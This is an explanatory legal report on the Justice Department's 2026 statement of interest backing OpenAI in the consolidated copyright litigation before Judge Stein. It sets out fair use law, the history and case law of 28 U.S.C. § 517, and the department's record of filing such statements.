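# The Justice Department's Statement of Interest in the OpenAI Copyright Litigation: The § 517 Power, Its Use in Copyright Cases, and the Weight Courts Give It

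## The OpenAI lawsuits and the government's filing

On September 1, 2026, the United States Department of Justice filed a statement of interest in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a group of private lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan. A statement of interest is a brief in which the department tells a court the view of the United States in a case to which the United States is not a party. The authors and news publishers suing accuse OpenAI and its investor Microsoft of copying their work without permission to build large language models (LLMs), including those that generate text for OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The department sided with OpenAI on the central issue, writing in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) that the government has a strong interest in Stein "rejecting any argument that training LLMs on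 copyrighted texts violates copyright law".

Michael Weisbuch, senior counsel to the Associate Attorney General, signed the 19-page brief. The department filed it under Section 517 of Title 28 of the US Code, which lets the Attorney General send lawyers to attend to the interests of the United States in a pending suit. The copy in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) bears docket number 1682 and the label "All Matters", so the brief addresses every suit in the group. For simplicity, the department's lawyers mention only the New York Times and OpenAI. The filing appears to be the first time the US government has weighed in on any of the dozens of lawsuits over AI training, Brittain reported for Reuters in *Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

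Building a language model takes several steps, and each can raise its own copyright question. A developer first collects an enormous body of text. It then trains the model on copies of that text, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers to predict the next word. The finished model answers users' prompts. The department asked for a ruling only on the training step. It took no position on how OpenAI obtained its copies, and it allowed that an output reproducing a protected work may need separate treatment. A good part of the plaintiffs' case concerns those two issues.

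### How the suits came together

The litigation began as separate cases. The Authors Guild, a writers' advocacy group, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Other plaintiffs sued in Manhattan and in the Northern District of California. In March 2025, Judge Stein narrowed the Times's case but let it continue, according to OPB's *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025).

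The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges that can send related suits to one court, then moved the pretrial work to New York. Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al* gives the date as April 3, 2025. In multidistrict litigation (MDL), one judge handles the exchange of evidence and the pretrial rulings for suits that otherwise remain separate. Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* explains that this MDL brought together about a dozen suits, some already consolidated in New York and others from California.

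The plaintiffs are a proposed class of book authors and a group of news publishers. Thirteen well-known writers, including John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, lead the proposed class along with the Authors Guild and some companies that hold the writers' copyrights. The news publishers are the Times, the Daily News and its sister papers, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. They say OpenAI took 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

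All of this concerns older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. Ziff Davis tried to include newer ones in its suit. On December 15, 2025, *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) dismissed two of Ziff Davis's claims, narrowed another, and stayed the case for models outside the MDL, such as OpenAI's o1.

The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that OpenAI employees began downloading books in 2018 from Library Genesis, a pirate site that the US Trade Representative has listed as a "notorious market" since 2017. It says OpenAI then copied the books again to train models that can produce competing books in minutes. It also accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of what the Authors Guild has called "trading the books between them as currency", and argues that Microsoft is liable for OpenAI's infringement because Microsoft profited from it and was able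 to control it.

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 trained on books from the pirate site Library Genesis, and says that no later model at issue did. It argues that the downloading was part of one larger use, training, whose purpose is to extract statistical patterns of language that nobody owns. It also says that ChatGPT hardly ever repeats the books. OpenAI's expert examined outputs from 20 million conversation logs and found 14 passages that matched the plaintiffs' books exactly or nearly exactly, 12 of them 32 words or shorter. The plaintiffs' expert got more of the text by giving the models passages from the books and instructing them to continue. The longest unbroken stretch from more than 5.3 million prompts was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, less than one percent of the novel.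 Microsoft (2026) filed its own brief in the book cases, arguing that training an LLM is fair use as a matter of law.

The Times puts more weight on competition. It accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of free-riding on its journalism to build substitutes for it, and it alleges that ChatGPT has sometimes repeated its articles verbatim, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case over training* (2026). OpenAI again responds with a count, which PPC Land reported as 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs. This figure is compatible with the publishers' 10.8 million because OpenAI is counting text its models produced, while the publishers are counting what went into them. Much of the legal argument is about which of the two matters.

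### The law Stein has to apply

Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work and to distribute copies of it. Training involves copying whole texts, so a developer without a license needs a legal excuse. OpenAI's is fair use, the defense in Section 107 of the act. Congress drew no bright line there. It listed four factors for courts to weigh together, case by case:

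1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, compared with the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Most of the dispute is over the first and last of these factors. Under factor one, judges ask whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character and does not merely replace the original. A commercial use can still pass this test. Under factor four, they ask whether the use harms the market for the original, especially by offering the public a substitute.

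*Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 decision of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, shows how the factors interact. Google had scanned entire books without permission to build a search tool that showed users short snippets. The court found this to be fair use because searching a book serves a different purpose from reading it, and the snippets revealed too little to substitute for the book. The decision binds Stein, whose court is in the Second Circuit. OpenAI compares its training to Google's scanning, while the authors answer that OpenAI used their books to build a product that writes books.

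Fair use is a defense, so OpenAI has the burden of proving it. But OpenAI reads Second Circuit law as requiring the copyright owner to first identify a legally protected market that the copying has harmed.

Both sides have asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. He may grant it only if there is no genuine dispute over a material fact, meaning one that could change the outcome. The authors say AI-generated books are diluting the market for theirs, while OpenAI says the authors cannot point to any particular lost sale. That dispute is material only if competition from new, non-infringing books counts as harm under factor four. If it does, Stein may need a jury to decide the facts.

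### Two California rulings and a Copyright Office report

Two judges in the Northern District of California ruled within days of each other in June 2025 on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) describes both decisions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use, and he called the technology "spectacularly" transformative. He did not extend that ruling to copies Anthropic had taken from pirate sites and allegedly kept as a permanent library. He sent the claim over those copies to trial, and Anthropic then agreed to settle with a class of authors for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book.

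In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vincent Chhabria also found training "highly transformative" and ruled for Meta. The author plaintiffs had produced no evidence that Meta's Llama models reproduced their protected writing or had hurt their sales.

The two judges disagree about market dilution, the theory that AI output can harm the market for a work by flooding it with competing works, even if none of them copies it. Alsup rejected the theory, reasoning that copyright law does not recognize competition from non-infringing works as a harm. Chhabria thought the theory could defeat a fair use defense, and he wrote that developers will generally need to pay for the works they train on. The authors who sued Meta lost on this point because they barely argued it and offered no evidence for it. Since Meta won anyway, the law professor Matthew Sag regards Chhabria's discussion as dicta, meaning remarks that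 were not necessary to the result. Stein does not have to follow either decision, because one district judge's ruling does not bind another.

In a third case a few months earlier, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a Delaware judge rejected a fair use defense from a company that had trained a legal research tool on the headnotes of Westlaw, its direct competitor. The judge noted that the tool did not involve generative AI, so the ruling is of limited help to the plaintiffs here. Dunning and Bepko wrote that, as of April 2026, no federal appeals court had decided a fair use case about AI training. They expected Stein to look to two Second Circuit opinions by Judge Pierre Leval, *Authors Guild v. Google* and a 2025 opinion that defines market harm in terms of substitution. That definition is closer to Alsup's reading of factor four than to Chhabria's.

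The US Copyright Office, under Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, had already released a prepublication version of its study of generative AI training in May 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The office found that training can often be transformative, but is less so where a model's output is substantially similar to the works it trained on or occupies the same market. It endorsed market dilution as a harm under factor four, alongside the more familiar harms of lost sales and lost licensing fees, though it called the theory "uncharted territory".

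The Office's guidance does not bind any court, as Dunning and Bepko point out. But it is awkward for the Justice Department, which asked Stein to reject a theory that another part of the federal government had accepted sixteen months earlier. The department addressed the conflict in a footnote, where it also noted that Perlmutter was challenging her removal from office.

### From an industry request to the end of briefing

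Technology companies' allies had been asking for federal help for some time. On October 27, 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reported that the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group backed by large technology companies, was urging President Trump to issue an executive order. The order would direct the Justice and Commerce departments to oppose the certification of large plaintiff classes in generative AI copyright suits and to argue against "heavily compounded" statutory damages. Copyright owners can claim these damages for each work without proving an actual loss, so the total grows quickly when a class covers millions of works.

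The department's filing came ten months later and addressed the merits of fair use, not class certification. The order of events does not show that the request led to the filing.

In March 2026 Stein agreed to move the deadline for the last summary judgment briefs from October 16 to November 6, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) noted. The department filed its brief on September 1. OpenAI, Microsoft, the authors and the news publishers all moved for summary judgment on September 4, so the department's lawyers finished their brief before the evidence in those motions reached the docket. For the facts of the case, they relied on the Times's allegations, an earlier opinion by Stein and OpenAI's own account of its safeguards.

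Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that a win for the Times on the motions could upend the AI industry's business models, while a win for OpenAI and Microsoft could weaken publishers' ability to control and charge for the use of their work. The news publishers answered the defendants on October 23 in a 76-page brief. They argued that fair use covers neither training on their articles nor retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot fetches documents and uses them to answer, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also denied having given OpenAI an implied license.

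People and groups outside the case then filed amicus ("friend of the court") briefs, which usually require the court's permission. Harfield (2026), in *Majority of … Amicus Briefs Support Plaintiff Copyright Owners*, counted 52 by November 3 and found that most backed the plaintiffs. Harfield wrote for the Copyright Alliance, which had itself filed a brief supporting them. Stein approved 56 briefs on November 6, according to Hendrix. Book publishers, record labels and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and the Chamber of Progress supported OpenAI and Microsoft.

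Some filers took neither side. The Wikimedia Foundation told Stein that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). On October 30, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 favorable filings and listed the US government's last.

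The parties have finished their summary judgment briefs. On November 24, the Authors Guild announced in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) that Stein would next schedule a hearing and then decide. No news of a hearing date or ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

Stein will therefore consider the government's brief along with the parties' briefs and the 56 from outsiders when he decides. This raises the questions of whether a judge should give a statement of interest more weight than an outsider's brief, and how unusual it is for the Justice Department to file such a statement in a private copyright dispute.

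## What Section 517 allows and what it leaves to the judge

The legal authority for the September 2026 filing is a single sentence, Section 517 of the U.S. Code's *Title 28*. It lets the Attorney General send the Solicitor General, "or any officer of the Department of Justice", to any state or federal judicial district "to attend to the interests of the United States in a suit pending" in a federal or state court, or to attend to any other interest of the United States. It does not mention briefs, deadlines or judges, so most of what lawyers know about statements of interest comes from court decisions and the department's own practice.

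### The words of the statute

Section 517 first names the Solicitor General, who represents the United States in the Supreme Court, but "any officer" also includes officials well below that rank. Weisbuch signed the September 2026 filing under the names of Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Brett Shumate, the head of the department's Civil Division. Nobody from the US Attorney's office in Manhattan, the department's local branch, signed it.

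The word "may" in Section 517 lets the Attorney General choose whether to send a department officer. The statute does not require the department to show the judge an order from the Attorney General. In this case, the department's lawyers told Judge Stein only that the United States "appears pursuant to" Section 517.

The destination can be any court, federal or state, as long as a suit is pending there. The suit can be at any stage.

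The purpose is less clear, because Congress never defined "interests". In *The Dark Side of Antitrust Statements of Interest*, the law professor Bartholomew (2024) calls the term ambiguous and describes a stated interest as the only condition for filing. Government lawyers have read the term broadly. In 1969, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold took it to mean the country's "long-range interests", beyond money or success in the particular lawsuit.

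In the OpenAI case, the Department of Justice cited interests in a competitive American AI industry, national security, and "sovereign interests" in the proper interpretation of the Constitution and the Copyright Act. It did not claim that the government owned anything at stake. In a footnote, it said it was not contending that the government had authorized or consented to OpenAI's conduct, or that the conduct was for the government's benefit. If it had made those arguments, Section 1498 of Title 28 could have turned some of the plaintiffs' claims into claims against the United States.

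### From 1789 to the present text

Section 35 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 created the office of Attorney General. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Attorneys' Manual* (1988), the section gave the Attorney General power to "prosecute and conduct all suits in the Supreme Court" that concerned the United States. Bartholomew traces Section 517 to this act, which also made the Attorney General an adviser on questions of law. But the 1789 act did not provide for sending lawyers into suits between other parties.

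Government lawyers went to court anyway. *The Statement of Interest as a Tool in Federal Civil Rights Enforcement* (Zapana, 2017) gives the example of the *Cassius*, a French ship that private parties sued in Pennsylvania in the 1790s. At the President's direction, the local federal attorney filed a "suggestion" that the court had no jurisdiction over an official French vessel.

Congress supplied the missing language on June 22, 1870, in the act that created the Justice Department. Bartholomew compared the 1870 wording with its later versions in Section 367 of the Revised Statutes, Section 316 of the old Title 5, and today's Section 517. The substance never changed. Congress moved the sentence to Title 28 in 1966, and the official notes record only where it came from. Court decisions about the older versions therefore still help in interpreting Section 517.

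Section 517 ends with "any other interest of the United States", so its text does not easily support limiting it to suits involving foreign sovereigns and their property. Zapana writes that these were the only private suits in which the government had intervened or filed briefs up to 1870, and one could argue that Congress had only them in mind. The legislative record gives that argument little support, since Bartholomew found no definition of the government's interest in the bills or the House reports. Congress also did not tell courts how much weight to give a statement.

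### How a statement reaches the judge

A statement of interest can begin with a request from another agency, as it did in a 1963 case from Stein's district, *International Products Corporation v. Koons* (Friendly, 1963). International Products was suing its former president and wanted to keep secret some deposition testimony about payments to officials of a South American government. An assistant secretary of state wrote to the Attorney General on June 5 asking for support. The next day, at the Attorney General's direction, the US Attorney in Manhattan filed a "suggestion of interest" with the letter attached, telling the judge that limiting disclosure would help American foreign policy. In the September 2026 filing, the Justice Department mentions no such request and relies on executive orders and a White House policy framework to show the government's interest.

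Federal regulations require the Solicitor General to approve every amicus brief the government files in an appeals court or the Supreme Court. Zapana found no such requirement for statements of interest in trial courts, and no published guidelines on when the department should file one. The department may still consult the Solicitor General informally. If the OpenAI litigation reaches the Second Circuit and the department wants to repeat its argument there as an amicus, it will need the Solicitor General's approval, which it did not need in September.

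The department did not ask Stein for permission to file. In the first footnote, its lawyers explained why by quoting *Gil v. Winn Dixie Stores*, a 2017 decision from southern Florida, which says that Section 517 "contains no time limitation and does not require the Court's leave". They also cited two similar later decisions, *Karnoski v. Trump* from eastern Michigan and *United States ex rel. Lynch v. University of Cincinnati Medical Center* from southern Ohio.

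This describes the statute correctly, but all three decisions come from trial courts outside New York, so none binds Stein. They also cover only whether the department may file without asking permission. A law can allow that and still leave the judge free to disregard the brief.

The department has sometimes asked for permission to file a statement, as it did in 2022 in the *Zafirov* case in a federal court in Florida. Mizelle (2022), in *Order on Motion for Leave to File Statement of Interest*, granted the request and gave the department nine days to clarify its position on the two issues it had identified. The same court was less receptive to an earlier motion to file a statement supporting Spain in a dispute over a shipwreck. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Odyssey Marine Exploration, Inc. v. Unidentified, Shipwrecked Vessel* called that motion untimely and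 found that it broke a local rule on requests to submit extra memoranda. Asking for leave gives a judge an easy opportunity to refuse, so the department has a practical reason to rely on *Gil* and file without asking.

Section 517 sets no deadline, so the timing of statements varies widely. Zapana found one filed less than two weeks after the complaint and another filed about eight years into the litigation. The statement in the OpenAI case came almost three years after the Authors Guild sued, but three days before the parties moved for summary judgment, so the plaintiffs had time to answer it in their briefs.

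Parties who object can ask the judge to strike the statement, that is, remove it from consideration, but according to *Gil*, courts have generally denied such motions. In *Alvey v. Gualtieri*, a Florida suit against a county sheriff, the sheriff moved to strike on September 28, 2016. The plaintiff opposed the motion, the United States obtained leave to respond, and the court denied the motion on October 17 (Covington, 2016). According to a passage of *Gil* quoted in *Creedle v. Gimenez et al*, the motion failed because the statement was timely, was not redundant and offered a "valuable perspective".

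*Ferrand v. Schedler*, a case in the Eastern District of Louisiana, is closer to Stein's situation. The judge there refused to strike a statement of interest while several motions for partial summary judgment were pending, all about the meaning of a federal voter registration law.

Bartholomew cites a 2016 Minnesota decision for the point that a judge does not have sufficient grounds to strike a statement just because it may lengthen a case or raise its cost. A party can also make the more modest request for a chance to reply, as the plaintiff in the shipwreck case did in case the judge allowed the government's statement.

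### Intervention and amicus briefs compared

The government can also take part in a private suit by intervening, which means joining as a party. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 24 gives an outsider a right to intervene if it files a timely motion, it has an interest in the property or transaction at issue, the outcome could impair that interest, and it cannot count on the existing parties to protect that interest. The rule also lets a judge admit an outsider whose claim or defense shares a question of law or fact with the case. Section 2403(a) of Title 28 entitles the United States to intervene when a federal suit calls into question the constitutionality of an act of Congress affecting the public interest.

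| | Statement of interest | Intervention by the United States | Private amicus brief in a district court | Government amicus brief on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission from the court** | Section 517 requires none, though some judges have insisted on it | Rule 24 requires a motion; Section 2403(a) gives a right in constitutional challenges | Usually needed, at the judge's discretion | None needed; Appellate Rule 29 exempts the government |
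| **Approval inside the department** | The Attorney General's authority; no regulation requires the Solicitor General's approval | The Attorney General directs the litigation | Not applicable | The Solicitor General must approve, under 28 C.F.R. § 0.20(c) |
| **Rights in the case** | To submit a brief; anything more is up to the judge | Those of a party | To submit a brief; anything more is up to the judge | To submit a brief, without a party's rights |
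| **Does the judgment bind the filer?** | No | Yes | No | No |

A statement of interest is closest to a private amicus brief. The filer can argue about the issues the parties have raised, but cannot add new ones or appeal. Some trial judges have let a private amicus do more, such as argue in court. Zapana found no case of the federal government taking on this larger role without becoming a party. It apparently tried once, in a 2005 Pennsylvania case, when the department used its statement of interest to ask for oral argument, but the judge refused.

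The department's statement differs from a private amicus brief mostly in how it gets filed. The outsiders who filed the 56 amicus briefs in the OpenAI litigation had to wait for Stein's approval, while the department filed its brief without waiting for it.

Intervention would have made the department a named party, bound by the judgment and probably responsible for many more briefs. Zapana places intervention at one end of a spectrum, for cases that affect the government's own rights so seriously that it might have grounds to sue. Statements of interest are at the other end, for cases in which the department has less at stake and wants to commit few resources. Lower stakes fit a little awkwardly with a brief that calls American leadership in AI critical, though saving resources is also a sensible reason to choose a statement.

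The department probably could not have intervened as of right. The fair use dispute is mainly about how to read the Copyright Act, so Section 2403(a) does not obviously apply. Under Rule 24, the department would have had to explain why OpenAI and Microsoft would not adequately defend AI training. It avoided that question by filing a statement of interest, and if Stein rules against OpenAI, the judgment will not bind the United States.

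### Who can review the Attorney General's choice

A plaintiff who argued that the government has no real interest in a private copyright suit would first have to overcome the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Falkowski v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1986). Falkowski worked for the commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, and wanted a government lawyer to defend her in a suit brought by Bertram Perry. The commission had certified that she was acting within the scope of her duties when she recorded a conversation, although it thought the recording improper. The Department of Justice refused. In its later petition to the Supreme Court, it quoted its original explanation, which pointed to the "clearly personal nature of the dispute".

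Falkowski asked the courts to review that refusal, but the D.C. Circuit held that they could not. Federal law exempts decisions "committed to agency discretion" from ordinary judicial review, and the court found that no statute, regulation or administrative practice "furnishes any standard" for judging the Attorney General's decisions under Section 517. It added that apparently no one had ever successfully challenged the Attorney General's discretion over representing federal employees. The court did not rule out a claim that a refusal violated the Constitution.

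*Falkowski* would be a serious problem for anyone who sued the Attorney General over the decision to send a lawyer. It helps the department much less when a judge declines to consider a statement of interest. The case concerned a refusal to provide a lawyer, so the court had no reason to discuss whether a trial judge must accept such a statement. A judge who declines to consider one is managing a docket, which doesn't require a standard for reviewing the Attorney General's decisions.

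State courts reached a similar view of the Attorney General's discretion in the 1940s. Bartholomew describes two Illinois decisions that left it to the Attorney General to decide whether a private suit involved a federal interest. The later one added that the Attorney General must not use the power arbitrarily or capriciously.

Other courts have looked for an actual federal interest. The best-known example is the Fifth Circuit's *Calhoun County v. Roberts* (1943), a dispute over an engineer's unpaid fee for a Florida bridge. Federal money had helped pay for the bridge, and the government had bought the bonds that financed it. A government lawyer appeared in the trial court to protect the leftover construction fund, then asked the appeals court to reconsider a ruling that might let the engineer collect from that fund.

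The Fifth Circuit doubted that the United States was enough of a party to demand a rehearing, but it considered the motion, noting that courts had long accepted this kind of help from the Attorney General. It cited an 1854 case about the boundary between Florida and Georgia, in which the Supreme Court let the Attorney General introduce evidence and examine witnesses without making the United States a party. So the government's appearance under these statutes can, if the court agrees, involve much more than filing a brief.

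But the Fifth Circuit said that when the government appears in a case, it must do so to protect its own interests and "not to aid or assist either litigant". By then the government had sold the bonds, which had passed to the public. The court could not see what the United States still stood to lose, so it denied the motion.

This case is the most useful authority for someone who thinks the department is simply helping OpenAI, but it has two weaknesses. First, the judges read the government's argument before rejecting it, and they also rejected it on the merits, because they thought they had the power to reopen the question of the fund. Second, the government's interest in that case was financial and had plainly ended. The department's claimed interest in AI policy is broader and harder to disprove, and a brief can serve a real government interest while also helping one side.

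Robinson took a stricter view in *Cavanaugh v. Saul* (2005). That dispute was over whether a US Attorney could take part in a deposition, not over a statement of interest, although Bartholomew describes the case as the rejection of a US Attorney's "statement". The plaintiffs, who were suing over the management of a federal employees' retirement plan, wanted to question Matthew Schlapp, a former White House political director. The US Attorney in Washington worried that Schlapp might reveal privileged information.

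At a hearing, Magistrate Judge Robinson asked for legal authority for the US Attorney to take part, and the government's lawyer had none ready. The US Attorney had not identified a privilege and did not expect Schlapp to have much privileged material. Robinson held that a "conclusory assertion of an interest" was not enough under Section 517 and barred the government's lawyers from taking part. To explain what would be enough, Robinson cited a 1976 Third Circuit decision that approved a government role in matters that "affect the public at large". The department's brief in the OpenAI case would easily pass that test. It devotes more than three pages to the government's interest, and the use of copyrighted text to train AI plainly affects many people.

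### Judges who said no

When judges have refused a statement of interest, it has mostly been because of its timing or usefulness. In *United States ex rel. Gudur v. Deloitte Consulting LLP* (Lake, 2007), a fraud suit in Texas, summary judgment motions were pending. According to Bartholomew, the test there was whether the government's submission was "timely and useful" or otherwise necessary to the administration of justice. Bartholomew cites the decision in saying that judges have complete discretion to accept or reject a statement, and that they usually reject only late ones.

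In *LSP Transmission v. Lange* (2018), a federal judge in Minnesota declined to consider the Antitrust Division's statement because of its "unjustified delay" and because everyone else had finished briefing. During a telephone hearing in March 2022, an Illinois judge denied the department's motion to file an antitrust statement in *Deslandes v. McDonald's*. Bartholomew lists both rulings as outright rejections.

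The reasoning in *Lange* would be hard to use against the September 2026 filing, which came before the summary judgment motions. The filing's usefulness is more debatable. OpenAI and Microsoft are well represented, and their lawyers make the same fair use case at greater length, with evidence the department did not have. The department can reply that only it can speak for the United States about national security or federal policy.

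In *Ruckh v. CMC II, LLC et al*, Merryday (2017) went further than any of these judges and questioned whether Section 517 authorizes statements of interest at all. The case arose under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person, called a relator, sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The government may take over the suit, but in *Ruckh* it declined, and the relator won almost $348 million after a six-week trial. Five years and a day after declining, the government asked to file a statement supporting the verdict.

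Merryday called a statement of interest "a euphemism for an advocate's brief" and denied the request for three reasons. First, Section 517 is in a part of the Code that organizes the Justice Department, and in Merryday's view it only lets the Attorney General delegate work to subordinates. When Congress wants to give the United States a right to take part in a suit, it does so clearly, as in Section 2403(a). Second, Merryday found that the government had no interest the relator was failing to protect. A "generic interest" in the development and correct application of the law was not enough, since the government could claim one in every federal case. Third, the False Claims Act limits what the government can do after it has left a case to the relator.

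The last of these reasons depends on the False Claims Act and does not apply to copyright cases. Merryday was also dealing with a request made after trial, when the government had already passed up its chance to run the case. Not all of Merryday's colleagues read Section 517 this way. Covington had refused to strike a statement six months earlier, and Mizelle later let the government file in *Zafirov*, which was also a False Claims Act case. In a 2006 decision that Zapana quotes, the Third Circuit said that the executive branch has statutory authority to file a statement of interest "in any case in which it is interested".

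So Merryday's reading of the statute is a minority view, though Bartholomew goes too far in calling the department's authority undisputed. The objection to a generic interest is stronger, and it applies to part of the September 2026 filing, because the department's "sovereign interests" in the proper interpretation of federal law are very close to the interest that Merryday rejected. Its claims about national security and the AI industry are more specific. They may be weak reasons to read the Copyright Act in OpenAI's favor, but the relator in *Ruckh* could have had no comparable interests, and they make it unlikely that Stein would refuse to consider the brief for lack of an interest.

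## How the department has used statements of interest

The government first entered private lawsuits to protect its own interests, such as its property, its employees and its relations with other countries. The Justice Department still does this, but it now also files statements of interest to argue how judges should read federal laws at issue in private disputes. Two academic studies trace this change, but neither goes past 2022, so the recent record has to come from the department's own list and from news reports.

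### 614 cases since 1925

Zapana, then a Harvard law student, searched the internet, the federal courts' online filing system and three commercial legal databases for references to government statements in trial courts. The search found 614 cases since 1925 in which the United States filed a statement without becoming a party. Only 17 were in state court.

Zapana classed 490 of the cases (80%) as "traditional" because the government had a proprietary, administrative or institutional interest in them. Of these, 310 dealt with federal property, contracts, records or employees, 156 with foreign policy, and 24 with the constitutional power of Congress, including its power to override state law. The first group includes 195 suits under the False Claims Act, the antifraud law behind *Ruckh*, in which the government's own money is at stake.

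The other 124 cases (20%) involved what Zapana calls "modern" interests, mostly civil rights. Sixty were about disability rights, 11 about prisoners' rights, seven about policing, six about voting rights and four about data privacy. The department filed ten of the modern statements in the Southern District of New York, Judge Stein's court, more than in any other district that Zapana named.

The earliest modern statement dates from February 1994. The modern share then rose quickly:

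| Period | Cases found | Modern cases | Modern share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2006 | 159 | 7 | 4.4% |
| 2006–2011 | 242 | 35 | 14.5% |
| 2012 to about the end of 2015 | 213 | 83 (probably 82) | 38.5% |

The 83 looks like a slip for 82. With 82, the three periods total 124, and 82 is 38.5% of 213, the share Zapana gives.

The totals are less reliable than the shares. Courts began putting their records online fairly recently, and Zapana warned that the search probably missed most federal statements from before 2000 and most state court ones. The search can also miss statements with unexpected titles, because the department has no fixed name for these briefs and has called them "suggestions of interest" and "amicus briefs", among other things. So the table does not prove that the department filed more statements in 2006–2011 than in the previous eighty years. The rise in the modern share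 is more reliable, because missing records could explain it only if old civil rights statements were much harder to find than old statements about subjects such as federal contracts.

### About 40 antitrust cases

Bartholomew studied only antitrust cases from 2009 to 2022, using the department's public list and searches of the same three commercial databases. The number of cases is unclear because the article's text gives 40, its chart of filings by administration adds up to 39, and a garbled footnote seems to give 42.

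The chart shows four statements from the Obama administration, 22 from the first Trump administration and 13 from the Biden administration, which was not quite halfway through its term when the count ended. In 14 of the 39 statements (36%), the department opposed enforcement, meaning that it argued against the party trying to use the antitrust laws. The share was almost the same under both parties, at eight of 22 under Trump and six of 17 under the two Democrats.

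Civil rights statements are much more one-sided. Zapana found that the vast majority supported the person claiming the right. A statement that helps a corporate defendant, as the September 2026 filing helps OpenAI, is therefore far more usual in antitrust cases than in civil rights cases.

With only 39 statements, reclassifying two or three would noticeably change these percentages. Bartholomew kept the dataset on file instead of publishing it. At least one generalization in the article is too strong. Bartholomew writes that the department opposed enforcement in cases brought by other government enforcers, but also describes a 2022 statement supporting the District of Columbia's attempt to revive its antitrust suit against Amazon.

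### From the government's own affairs to "correct application"

The United States had an obvious stake in most of Zapana's traditional cases. In August 1994, the department filed a statement in *Jones v. Clinton*, a private suit against the sitting president. In December 2008, it filed in suits against Libya, where a judgment could affect American diplomacy. A 2005 brief in *Kallas v. Pfizer*, a suit against a drug company, belongs to the smaller group, which concerns the power of Congress.

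Civil rights statements rest on a different interest, enforcing a statute. In *Napper v. County of Sacramento*, patients sued in 2010 to stop a California county from closing most of its privately run outpatient mental health centers and moving thousands of people to county clinics. The department told the judge that the plan would probably violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires governments to serve people with mental disabilities in the community where possible. No federal property was at stake, but Congress had explicitly authorized the department to write regulations under that part of the act, so the department had an official interest in how judges interpreted it.

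The link to a statute can be looser. In a 2015 statement opposing the arrest of homeless people in Boise, Idaho, the department cited an interest in "breaking the cycle of poverty and criminalization". Zapana used this as an example of an interest not tied to any federal law.

In antitrust cases, the department came to claim a broader interest within a decade. Bartholomew found that between 2009 and 2013 it filed statements either at a judge's invitation or to comment on the terms of a class settlement, as it did in the Google Books litigation. In 2018, its lawyers began to describe the department as "principally responsible" for enforcing the federal antitrust laws and to claim "a strong interest in the correct application" of them. They used this language in 2019 in *Oscar Insurance v. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Florida*, a dispute between two health insurers, where the department agreed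 with Oscar that an exemption for the insurance business did not protect its rival.

The department kept using this wording under the Biden administration. In February 2023 it told an Illinois court that a suit over repairs to John Deere equipment affected its interest in "promoting a correct interpretation of the federal antitrust laws".

Merryday's objection in *Ruckh* to a "generic interest" also applies to this formula, though in antitrust the department can at least cite its own enforcement work. Bartholomew thinks even that claim is inflated, because private plaintiffs brought 94% of the civil antitrust cases filed in the year to September 2022. The department extended the same idea to the Copyright Act, which copyright owners mostly enforce themselves, when it cited "sovereign interests" to Stein.

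### The record since January 2025

No department-wide count of statements appears to exist for the years after Zapana's study. The best substitute is the Antitrust Division's list, *Statements of Interest*, last updated on July 7, 2026. It has 21 entries since President Trump's second term began on January 20, 2025, or about 14 a year. That is roughly double the pace of the two previous terms, with 31 entries in Trump's first and 28 in Biden's. The busiest year is still 2019, with 18.

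These comparisons are rough. The list counts documents, so a reply or supplement adds an entry without adding a case. It is also incomplete, omitting a January 2011 statement that Bartholomew cites in a dispute over trans-Pacific air fares. The list covers only one division, and the September 2026 filing would not belong on it because that filing came from elsewhere in the department.

Before that filing, the federal government had filed a statement in another suit against OpenAI. On January 10, 2025, ten days before Biden left office, the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, filed a joint statement in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

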